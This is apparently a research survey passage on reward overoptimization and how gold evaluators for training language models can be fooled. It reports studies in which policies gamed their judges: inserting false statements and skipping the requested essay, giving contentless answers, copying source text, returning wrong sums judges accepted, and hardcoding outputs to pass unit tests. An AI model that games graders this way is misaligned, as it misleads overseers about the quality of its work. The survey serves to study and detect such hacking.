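The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It graded each response from 0 to 9 at temperature 0. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because they could read its reasoning and train other models on it. They also considered Qwen3 a reasonable choice, but their proxies were Qwen3 models, and they wanted to avoid possible bias from using a gold judge in the same family.

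The gold's grades provided about 164,000 training examples for two kinds of proxy judge. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the grade directly. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to reproduce the gold's written reasoning as well as its grades, a step called distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for matching the gold. If the gold's grade was $s$ and the proxy's was $\hat s$, the reward was

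$$1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81},$$

or −1 if the proxy gave no valid grade. The second stage mainly fixed formatting, cutting the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

Liu and colleagues then trained three policies against these judges, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The longest runs took 1,200 steps and about 120 hours. The reward was the proxy's expected grade, $\sum_x x\,p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the proxy gives to grade $x$. This separates responses that would get the same whole-number grade. The gold judge, which had also done the labeling, graded the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

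### One curve collapses and the other keeps rising

With non-reasoning judges, the results resembled those of Gao and colleagues. Most policies eventually got the top grade of 9 from their proxy, while the gold score rose and then collapsed. Larger proxies delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the collapse. Neither did a KL penalty at any of four weights between 0.001 and 0.1.

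With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the proxy score also approached 9, but the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. On the usual reading of such curves, reasoning judges had largely solved overoptimization.

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs of the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge. The policy consistently failed to do what the user had asked and added false statements that made the response look correct. In one example, the user asked for a harmless essay and got none. The gold judge repeated the false statements as fact in its reasoning, found nothing adversarial in the response and graded it 9.

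The gold judge's prompt already included a warning about responses crafted to get a high grade and an instruction to treat them as very poor. Liu and colleagues had added this after seeing such responses in preliminary runs. They later changed the prompt's format, content and structure and added rules against this particular tactic, but the judge still didn't detect it.

### The deception also worked on GPT-4.1

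The policy might have found a quirk of one model, so Liu and colleagues also tested it on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with different prompts. There, GPT-4.1 compares each response with a baseline model's response instead of grading it alone. They also tested a second Llama policy, trained against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compares pairs of responses. The table gives the benchmark's style-corrected scores.

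| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against the grading judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | 36.4% | 8.2% |

An 8-billion-parameter model that scores far above a 70-billion-parameter relative and close to o3 should make a researcher suspicious. Both policies' responses contained content aimed at the judge, but the grading-judge policy did much worse on hard prompts, while the pairwise-judge policy did well on both sets. The pairwise-judge policy scored 99.2% and 97.2% without the style correction, which removed some of its advantage but left it roughly level with o3.

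### Agreement with the gold doesn't predict the outcome

Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely each proxy's grades matched the gold judge's on 738 examples. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They also trained several other proxies to find out why the reasoning judges behaved differently.

| Proxy judge | Agreement with gold | Gold score during policy training |
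|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.82 | Rises, then collapses |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with criteria written by the gold | 89.72 | Rises, then collapses |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.10 | Collapses |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.99 | Collapses |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.94 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.34 | Keeps rising |

The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge and the undistilled 8-billion-parameter judge have almost identical agreement, but only the undistilled one led to a collapse. The judge with the highest agreement in the table also led to one. Testing agreement on ordinary responses therefore couldn't have predicted which curves would turn down.

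The undistilled reasoning judges also wrote out their reasoning, and that didn't prevent a collapse. The length of the distilled reasoning mattered too. When Liu and colleagues distilled 8-billion-parameter judges from reasoning that averaged 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, the policies reached lower gold scores on average, and reward hacking was more severe with the 43-token judge than with the 200-token one.

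Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning, and not only its grades, can be critical to making it effective. Another explanation is that distillation also passes on the gold's weaknesses. When a policy exploits flaws that are specific to a proxy trained only on grades, the gold can still grade the bad responses low. A proxy that has learned to reason like the gold may accept the same false statements, so a policy that learns to mislead the proxy also learns to mislead the gold. Having the undistilled judges grade the deceptive responses would help test this explanation. If they graded the responses low, the proxy probably acquired the weakness by learning the gold's reasoning.

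If this explanation is right, the gold judge behind the rising curves had stopped working, while the one behind the collapsing curves still worked. It would also explain why choosing a gold judge from another model family didn't help. That precaution guards against errors from shared pretraining, but distillation copies the gold judge's tendencies directly into the proxy.

### How far the result generalizes

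The experiment has only one gold judge, and the clearest evidence of deception comes from policies that started from Llama-3.1-8B. The other two policies didn't reach the same level, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models. They report inspecting only one policy, so some of the increase in the other curves could be real improvement. The study also has no human ratings, although people would easily notice a missing essay.

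The proxies' access to the gold's reasoning is unusual. Human labelers normally record only a choice or a grade, and most synthetic experiments pass on only the gold's preferences, so a proxy trained on either can't imitate the reasoning behind them. Even distilling that reasoning doesn't guarantee that gold scores will rise. Policies trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still got worse under the gold, though less severely than those trained against a non-reasoning judge of the same size. The deception may therefore be less common in ordinary designs, but a single clear case shows that a high gold score doesn't prove the responses are good.

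### What a rising gold curve can mean

Suppose the gold judge and people both score a policy's honest responses 6 out of 9. The policy then learns to produce a deceptive response that the gold judge scores 9 and people would score 0.

| Share of deceptive responses | Average gold score | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 0.0 |

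Suppose one policy's honest responses improve from an average gold score of 6 to 7.5, while another policy's honest responses stay at 6 but half of its outputs deceive the gold judge into giving a 9. Both policies would average 7.5. Collecting more gold scores wouldn't distinguish them, and neither would the proxy score if the same text misleads the proxy.

A score can also improve because the scoring software fails. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system that rewrote a judge's instructions so badly that the judge stopped giving ratings. The software then filled in a default rating of 3 out of 5. This default happened to be closer to the human ratings, on average, than the judge's earlier ratings were, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. An experiment that assigns a default grade to unreadable verdicts could similarly produce a misleading gold curve.

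The sudden acceleration in Liu and colleagues' curves was a good reason to read the outputs, but it didn't prove deception, because a policy can also learn something useful suddenly. Experiments that stop early may miss the acceleration. If Liu and colleagues had stopped after 600 steps, half the length of the longest runs, they would have seen only a slow rise.

Reading a random sample of responses works well if the deception is common and easy to recognize. If one response in ten is deceptive, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If one in a hundred is deceptive, a 95% chance requires a sample of about 300. Subtle errors are harder to catch this way because they may mislead the reader as well as the judge.

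### Convincing errors without distillation

A policy can also mislead gold judges that were not used to train it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 policies on school mathematics problems using the same model's verdicts on its own answers. The judge had no reference answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy measured against a hidden answer key stayed near 20%.

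Zhou then gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to other judges. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers before the policy's training and 57% after, and Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% before and 92% after. The policy did not become more accurate, but Zhou's acceptance and accuracy figures imply that its overall pass rate would have risen from about 54% to 58% with Llama as the gold judge, and from 81% to 93% with Gemma. It would also have risen, from 50% to 57%, with a panel that passed an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accepted it.

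Zhou's answer format made this easier because it suppressed the policy's reasoning and kept its accuracy low. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a policy that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80 points. When the policies could reason before answering, the gap was about 9 to 13 points.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. This works when a program can check whether two final answers match, which isn't possible for open-ended tasks. For hard prompts, the Arena-Hard judge also has to write its own answer first, but the pairwise-judge policy still scored 86.2%.

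### Answers with no content

Some judges accept responses that make no attempt to answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges on ten very short responses with no answer in them. The judges had the correct answer available for comparison. On one set of questions from several subjects, the average acceptance rates were:

| Judge | Contentless responses accepted |
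|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% |
| o1 | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained to reject such responses | 0.0% |

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a policy trained against the Qwen2.5 72B judge began to produce only responses of this kind, each under 30 tokens long. If that judge had been the gold evaluator, the gold score would have stayed high. A plot of average response length would have shown the failure immediately, so it is much easier to catch than a convincing wrong answer.

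Whether a policy exploits a judge depends on both how often the policy produces a response pattern and how often the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, call the product of these two rates the pattern's exposure. Their starting policy produced contentless responses only 19 times in 174,760, so they added examples to its training data to make such responses more common. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12 main runs in which the policy exploited the judge, while the pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

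Accuracy was again a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit a judge. In the harder of the two problem sets, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the model it was based on, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one. Some judges rarely accept these responses. One with half a billion parameters accepted no pattern more than 0.4% of the time, and policies never exploited it.

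These experiments optimize a policy directly against the judge. A synthetic experiment optimizes it against a proxy instead, so a bad response raises the gold score only if the policy produces it, the proxy rewards it and the gold also scores it highly. Whether a gold that accepts contentless responses spoils the experiment can therefore depend on the proxy. Testing a candidate gold on a few such responses is quick, but more elaborate responses may still deceive a gold that passes.

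### Whether scalar reward models can fail in the same way

A scalar reward model doesn't produce reasoning that a proxy could imitate, but it can still give high scores to bad text, as in the election example from Bai and colleagues. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained policies to find responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores low. Human judges then compared these with ordinary responses. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the reward model gave the higher score to the response that people judged worse.

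| Reward model | Search for its weaknesses | Ordinary overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

Each figure is based on about 50 comparisons, so the differences between the three models are uncertain. The gap between the two columns is much clearer. Large reward models have serious weaknesses, but ordinary optimization finds them far less often than a deliberate search does.

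Bukharin and colleagues also used the 70-billion-parameter model as the gold in a synthetic experiment and trained 8-billion-parameter proxies on its preferences. When they searched for responses that misled a proxy, the gold gave very low scores to at least 93% of them. The gold mostly didn't share the proxies' weaknesses, even though a direct search easily found weaknesses in the gold itself. This resembles Liu and colleagues' result with undistilled judges, and it suggests that a proxy trained only on a gold's preferences is less likely to lead a policy to text that deceives the gold. However, the search relied on disagreement between two proxies, so it would have missed any error that both shared with the gold.

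The reward models also had different weaknesses. Responses that misled one Nemotron model didn't mislead the other, and transfer involving the Skywork model was weak. A reward model that wasn't used in training might therefore catch many of these responses. An LLM judge may not be a good substitute. For the 70-billion-parameter reward model, people judged 83% of the attacks successful, compared with 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and 24% for Llama 405B. The human and model judges saw samples of different sizes, but the gap between people and Llama 405B is large enough to suggest that the responses misled Llama 405B too.

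Checking whether a gold's scores depend on the prompt could reveal some of these weaknesses beforehand. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) examines how reward models score solutions when the question is missing or comes from a different problem. If a candidate gold gives a response nearly the same score when it is paired with the wrong question, it will probably also reward fluent text that doesn't answer the question asked.

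## Classifiers, tests and other programmatic scorers

A program that compares a final number with an answer key gives the same score however fluent the explanation is. The convincing wrong answers that raised pass rates in Zhou's experiment would all fail this check. But the program tests only what its rule covers, and the rule can contain mistakes.

| Kind of scorer | Input | Output | What it wrongly accepts | What it wrongly rejects |
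|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned classifier | A text, or a claim and its source | A probability for each category | Text with the usual surface features of a category | Good content in unusual wording |
| Text-overlap metric | A response and a reference or source | The share of matching words | A false statement made of the right words | A correct paraphrase |
| Answer checker or unit tests | An answer and a key, or a program and test inputs | Pass or fail | Lucky guesses and programs written only for the tests | Correct answers in an unexpected form |
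| Hand-written reward in a simulation | The simulation's states and the policy's actions | A number | Harm that the formula leaves out | Benefits that the formula leaves out |

### Learned classifiers

A sentiment classifier estimates the probability that a text is positive, and a toxicity classifier estimates the probability that it is abusive. An entailment classifier estimates whether a source passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers train these classifiers on labeled examples, so they can make mistakes for the same reasons as a reward model. If most of the abusive examples contained swear words, a toxicity classifier may give a low score to a politely worded threat.

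A classifier measures a narrower property than overall response quality, so its mistakes are easier to identify, but it also leaves out more of what people want. In Eisenstein and colleagues' entailment task, for example, the news summaries became shorter and lost most of their specific numbers.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a similar problem in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers questions using retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences in the answer that the passages support. A sentence copied from a passage is supported by definition, so policies learned to copy. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. With a penalty for copying, the policy declined to answer most questions.

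The paper's solution credits a sentence only if the passages support it, the policy didn't copy it, and it adds something to the question. In the median setting, this cut the error rate by 38%, as measured by an independent judge, and the policies wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. Human annotators confirmed the drop in errors. The two added conditions close only the loopholes the researchers had already seen, so a policy could still find others.

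Accuracy on ordinary examples is again a poor guide to what happens in training. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) used four entailment checkers as rewards for a medical question-answering agent. Whether the agent could learn from a checker depended on how much the checker's outputs varied during training, not on its held-out accuracy. A strong checker led to extremely short answers, less searching and eventually garbled language.

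A scorer that counts supported claims can reward irrelevant ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran FactGRPO, whose reward rises with the number of supported claims and depends little on their relevance. The policy added true but irrelevant filler. Its accuracy rose from 3.4% to 5.2% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but dropped sharply on another set, TruthfulQA. The method could therefore appear to help or hurt, depending on which set a researcher used as the gold.

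The classifier was the reward in all these experiments. A classifier used as the gold evaluator would have the same weaknesses, and they would affect the curve if the proxy also favored copying, brevity or filler.

### Text-overlap metrics

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes BLEU and ROUGE as traditional word-matching metrics that learned evaluators have begun to replace. The simplest form of ROUGE is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. If the reference is "The drug lowered blood pressure", the contradictory response "The drug never lowered blood pressure" scores 100% because it contains all five words, while the paraphrase "Patients' hypertension improved after treatment" scores 0% because it contains none.

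Metrics of this kind can also measure copying directly. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) uses two formulas. If an answer has $|A|$ tokens and the copied fragments have lengths $|f|$, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_f |f| \qquad\qquad \text{density}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_f |f|^2 .$$

A 100-token answer that copies one 60-token passage has a coverage of 0.6 and a density of 36. If it instead copies twelve separate five-token phrases, coverage is still 0.6 but density falls to 3. Density is therefore better than coverage for distinguishing wholesale copying from the reuse of technical terms.

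*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) trained policies to write dialogue replies and used an average of several standard metrics of text overlap and diversity as the gold score. The proxy combined METEOR, another overlap metric, with a classifier of the speaker's intent. Each part of the proxy stopped being useful beyond some level, which depended on how the two parts were correlated. The paper then used constrained reinforcement learning to keep each part within its useful range.

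Such a gold evaluator takes little compute and anyone can reproduce its scores exactly, which suits a study of how several rewards interact. But METEOR and the gold evaluator's overlap metrics both count matching words, so a reply that matches the reference's words but misses its meaning can raise both scores. The experiment therefore probably understates how early the replies started to get worse for a human reader.

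### When copying displaces the answer

An answer key can show what a policy loses when it optimizes word overlap. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained retrieval-augmented policies on word-matching rewards that take little compute, as stand-ins for the criteria of reference-free judges, which score an answer without a correct one to compare it with. Training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt, and a related method, GDPO.

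Many of the policies learned to copy the retrieved text word for word. On PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research, policies from the study's own trainer averaged 21% accuracy, compared with 51% for the base model. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more were less accurate (correlation −0.74). A reference-free judge would rate the copied responses as highly faithful, because everything in them comes from the source.

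Random guessing among three options would score about 33%, so an accuracy of 21% suggests that many responses gave no answer. Nagori counted only answers that the policy stated itself, and found that accuracy fell where copied text replaced the answer. Where the policy stated an answer before copying, the response kept the answer but was still full of unwanted text, which a gold evaluator that scores only the answer can't detect.

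Missing scores are another problem. RAGAS Faithfulness, a common automatic measure of whether the source supports an answer, gave no score for 28% to 41% of the heavily copying policies' answers, compared with 4% to 7% of the base model's. Suppose the measure scores 60% of the copying policy's answers, with an average of 0.95, and 95% of the base model's, with an average of 0.80. The copying policy appears better if missing scores are ignored, but counting them as zero lowers the averages to 0.57 and 0.76, and the base model appears better. Neither treatment is clearly right, so a researcher should report the share of missing scores alongside the average.

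Nagori tried to reduce the copying with a format penalty that levels off, but the penalty increased it. In a controlled comparison with six random seeds, the copying rate was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 with only a cleaning step. The copying also appeared in three model families. It occurred every time on papers published after the models' training data ended, so the policies weren't reciting memorized text.

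Copying isn't always harmful, however. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* found fewer unsupported statements in responses that copied more, and trained a model to copy deliberately. That model ranked first in the comparison on three datasets, including PubMedQA, and the paper reports accuracy gains of 12.2% to 24.5%. An overlap metric would give high scores to both this model and Nagori's policies, so distinguishing them requires checking the answers.

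### An answer key against LLM judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used an answer key to measure how policies exploit LLM judges. Wang fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,000 solutions to GSM8K problems, then trained them with GRPO on 5,473 other problems. The reward came from a fixed judge that was given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The gold evaluator was a short program that compared the policy's final number with the key on 200 held-out problems.

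The table shows some of the results after 150 steps. The last two rows come from a control in which the policy trained on the answer key itself.

| Source of reward | Policy | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B judge | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B judge | 0.5B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
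| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Answer key | 0.5B | 33% → 32% | – |
| Answer key | 1.5B | 61% → 65% | – |

No combination of judge and policy raised accuracy by more than about four points at any checkpoint, which is close to the sampling error with 200 problems. Most of the accepted wrong answers looked like ordinary solutions. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored it 0.82 out of 1.

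Training on the answer key serves as a control for interpreting the flat accuracy. On a larger set of 500 problems, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so a better reward would have helped that policy. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its flat accuracy under the stronger judges may be due to the short training run rather than the judges. Any experiment that uses an answer key as its gold evaluator can include this control with little extra work.

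Knowing the correct answers also lets a researcher measure a judge's false acceptances directly. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training. With the smaller policy, the share of wrong answers above the threshold then rose by very different amounts for judges of about the same size: from 16% to 47% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, from 28% to 76% for the 8-billion Llama judge, and from 27% to 89% for the 7-billion OLMo judge.

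Judges that separated correct from wrong answers better before training tended to be exploited less deeply. The rank correlation was −0.69 (interval −0.94 to −0.14) over 12 combinations. This is more encouraging than Liu and colleagues' finding that a proxy's agreement with the gold evaluator didn't predict a collapse. But the interval is wide, the combinations share judges and policies, and Wang's judges gave a verdict without reasoning first.

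Not every reference-free reward fails in this way. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* trained Qwen3-1.7B against a judge that outputs a probability of correctness, and accuracy on MATH500, a harder set of problems, rose by 4.65 points. The gap between the reward and correctness according to the answer key stayed stable throughout training. But on 1,758 problems that the base model mostly failed, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28 when 17% of the answers were correct, and training on the answer key worked better.

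The same paper cites evidence that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the reward is random. A rising score on an answer key therefore shows that the policy improved, but not that the reward was good. A comparison run with random rewards would show how much of the gain came from the reward.

### The same answer key can give two curves

Wang measured the policy's accuracy on the held-out problems with greedy decoding (temperature 0), and its accuracy during training with answers sampled at temperature 1.

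With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's sampled accuracy rose from 51% to 74% and then fell, which looks like classic overoptimization. But the policy's greedy accuracy started at 61%, never rose more than about 3.5 points, and ended at 59%.

Sampled and greedy accuracy use the same answer key, so the difference between them comes from the sampling. Early in training, the policy gave its most likely answer more consistently, and that answer was usually better than a random sample. After 50 steps, sampled accuracy on the held-out problems had risen by 23 points and greedy accuracy by 3.5 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 9.4. The same early rise in sampled accuracy appeared when the answer key was the reward, so it has little to do with the judge. A researcher who plotted only sampled accuracy could easily conclude that training on the proxy had improved the policy's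 mathematics.

Sampled accuracy also peaked too late to mark the start of exploitation. In 33 of 42 runs, the judge's false-acceptance rate had already risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100% before that peak.

Wang states that the study doesn't measure overoptimization in the sense of Gao and colleagues, because optimizing against the proxy never clearly helps first. The judges accepted many wrong answers from the start, and the policies learned to produce more of them. The experiment also covers only one set of problems, policies of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and two to four seeds per combination.

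### What a pass doesn't cover

An answer checker ignores everything before the answer. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) describes two results of this in medical question answering. Policies gave a final answer with no reasoning before it, or put their reasoning in a nonstandard format that exploited the reward. Missing reasoning may not matter to people who want only the answer, but it would probably matter a great deal to a doctor deciding whether to trust that answer. A policy can also reach the right answer through steps nobody can follow, and its accuracy would be the same.

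Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A policy with access to the inputs can write a program that returns the expected outputs for those inputs only. For example, a program with ten stored answers can pass ten tests of a sorting function without being able to sort any other list. The usual defense is to optimize against one set of tests as the proxy and use a hidden set as the gold. This works only if the hidden tests cover inputs that the visible ones don't. If both sets leave out empty lists, a program that crashes on them can pass both.

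Researchers can look for such holes before training. Wang cites a preregistered study by Zhang (2026) of policies that write code. The study audited the tests before training, and the results corresponded to how often incorrect programs later earned a reward.

### Checkers that reject correct answers

A program can also fail correct work. In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. It examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. A test can do this by requiring a function name or feature that isn't in the task description. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks, that year and judged about 30% of them to be broken.

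The two percentages aren't directly comparable. The first comes from tasks chosen because models failed them, so flaws should be more common there than in the rest of the set. The 82 or so flawed tasks make up at least 16% of all 500.

A fixed share of broken tasks lowers a gold curve without changing its basic shape. If 30% of the tasks are impossible to pass, a policy that improves from 40% to 60% on the others goes from 28% to 42% overall, so the gain looks smaller than it is. A perfect policy would level off at 70%, which might be mistaken for the limit of what training on the proxy can achieve. Some policies may still pass a flawed test because the original solution was in their training data, and those passes reflect memorization. OpenAI found that frontier models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench Verified problems.

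Mathematics checkers can reject correct answers because of notation. A rule that compares text may treat 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers, or reject "x = 3" when the key says "3". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that common rule-based checkers often make such errors, and that the problem grows as the policy gets stronger. Using a language model to compare the answers reduces these errors but, as Wang notes, the paper also found that policies still exploit these more accurate checkers, especially fine-tuned ones.

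Wang's experiment shows how quickly a policy's format can change. GSM8K solutions mark the final answer with "####". When the judge was a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, between 73% and 95% of training responses included the marker during the first 50 steps. Over the next 50 steps, at most 2% did. Wang's scoring program took the last number in the response when the marker was missing, and it measured a fall in greedy accuracy from 61% to 46.5% by step 150. A program that required the marker would have shown an almost total collapse in accuracy.

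Taking the last number also produces some errors. Wang and an AI agent checked 300 answers that a judge had accepted but the program had marked wrong, all from runs in which the format had drifted. The program had misread 17 of them (5.7%), 12 of which came from the larger policy paired with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The larger policy had seemed to exploit that judge slightly more deeply than the smaller one did, but the difference disappeared after correction for the misread answers.

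### How a parsing error can imitate overoptimization

Let $A$ be the share of answers that are correct and $f$ the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, the measured accuracy is $A(1-f)$. In the made-up example below, the policy improves throughout but gradually moves to a format that the checker parses poorly.

| Training step | True accuracy | Correct answers rejected | Measured accuracy |
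|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4% | 48.0% |
| 100 | 60% | 5% | 57.0% |
| 200 | 66% | 15% | 56.1% |
| 300 | 70% | 30% | 49.0% |

The measured curve rises, peaks near step 100 and falls almost to where it started. Between steps 100 and 200, true accuracy rises from 60% to 66%, but the share of correct answers that the checker recognizes falls from 95% to 85%, so measured accuracy falls slightly, from 57% to 56.1%. In general, if $A$ is true accuracy and $f$ is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, measured accuracy is $A(1-f)$, which can fall even while $A$ grows.

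The proxy score would probably keep rising too, since the policy is getting better at what the proxy rewards. The plot would then look just like overoptimization. A larger test set wouldn't help, because the error isn't random.

It is just as easy to mistake better formatting for better accuracy. Suppose true accuracy stays at 50%, but the checker initially rejects 20% of correct answers because of their format. Once the policy learns the expected format, measured accuracy rises from 40% to 50%. Many training runs begin with such a rise.

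Plotting the share of responses in the expected format next to the accuracy curve quickly reveals both errors, as does rescoring the saved responses with a more lenient program. If the decline disappears under the more lenient program, the format caused it. If it remains, as it did for Wang's policy with the missing markers, at least part of it is real.

### Hand-written rewards in simulated environments

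In a simulation, researchers can write down the true reward and compute it exactly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, which predates the experiment by Gao and colleagues. They built four environments and gave the agents proxy rewards that left out or misweighted part of the true reward. One environment simulates a highway with an entrance ramp, where the agent controls some of the cars. The true reward depends on average commute time, while one proxy rewards average speed.

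The two usually go together, but not always. If 95 cars drive at 100 km/h while 5 wait on the ramp, the average speed is 95 km/h. If all 100 merge and drive at 80 km/h, the average is 80 km/h. The proxy reward is higher for the first arrangement, even though five drivers never get to work. More capable agents found such behavior more often, reaching higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards than weaker agents. Sometimes the true reward dropped suddenly once the agent passed a certain level of capability. Wang points out that an experiment with only two policy sizes can't rule out such a threshold.

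Here the gold evaluator matches intent by definition, because the researchers decided what counts as good. That makes it useful for studying optimization, but it doesn't show that real commuters care only about average travel time.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) applies the same idea to written explanations. Its policies explain a decision by citing the features behind it, and a program computes exactly how good the explanation is. Reinforcement learning on the exact score for 150 steps raised the policy's score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. The researchers then trained policies against deliberately flawed scorers and used the exact score as the gold score.

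In one exploit, the policy cited eight features when only three determined the decision. Such a list is certain to include enough features to explain the outcome, so it passes a scorer that checks only for that. Training against an LLM judge did little harm, though. The exact score rose to 0.865, almost as high as when training on the exact reward, even though the judge's score reached its maximum of 1.0, so a maximum proxy score does not prove that the policy is hacking the proxy.

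A scorer that relied on an outdated policy gave training scores of only 0.62 and 0.46 in two runs, while the exact scores rose to 0.875 and 0.840. The scorer underrated the explanations but did not mislead the policy. According to the paper, this is because policies exploit a scorer where it is too generous toward something they can do. If so, a large difference between proxy and gold scores can be harmless when the proxy is merely too strict.

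An accurate rule can be a poor reward. When the reward depended only on the outcome, the policy had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, and the exact score drifted down to 0.714. Such a rule can still serve as the gold evaluator, which only has to measure the responses, not train the policy.

### Whether the results carry over to open-ended tasks

People usually care about overoptimization in tasks without an answer key, such as giving advice or writing a story. There is some reason to expect findings from checkable tasks to apply there. The training algorithms are the same, and in both cases they reinforce whatever the proxy overrates. Within each of Wang's three model families, the larger judge was exploited less deeply, and Gao and colleagues similarly found less overoptimization with larger proxies. The judges' errors were also similar, in that Liu and colleagues' gold judge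 repeated false statements and Wang's judge accepted a wrong sum, each taking a confident claim at face value.

Checkable tasks also make the causes of reward hacking easier to identify. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the true quality of an open-ended response is usually unobservable, that a judge's biases are hard to separate, and that nobody knows when hacking began. The paper therefore builds an environment in which researchers control the hacking. A detection method that fails there, where the right answer is known, is unlikely to work on essays.

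But open-ended quality has many degrees and many parts, so a policy can make an essay somewhat clearer and somewhat less honest at the same time. The changing balance between the two may make the score rise and then fall, which can't happen in this way when an answer is only right or wrong. The control with the answer key also showed that Wang's policies had little room to improve, so that experiment could hardly have produced the initial rise that Gao and colleagues saw.

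Some defenses, such as making the judge solve the problem first, don't carry over at all. The results differ even among mathematics tasks, since training against Wang's judges produced no measurable improvement in the policies, while training against the calibrated judge produced a clear gain.

The kinds of failure are therefore more likely to carry over to open-ended tasks than the measured figures are. Copying, filler and confident false claims have all appeared in more than one setting, so it makes sense to look for them in open-ended responses. The number of steps before a judge fails and the judge size that delays failure depend too much on the task to be reused elsewhere. A researcher who wants those figures for advice or stories needs to measure them on those tasks, with a gold evaluator that can score the responses.

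## Checking a gold against people and against a second gold

Researchers usually defend a gold for open-ended tasks by showing that it agrees with people on a test set of ordinary responses. But they then use it to score responses chosen for their high proxy scores, where its agreement with people can be much lower.

### High agreement overall and chance agreement after selection

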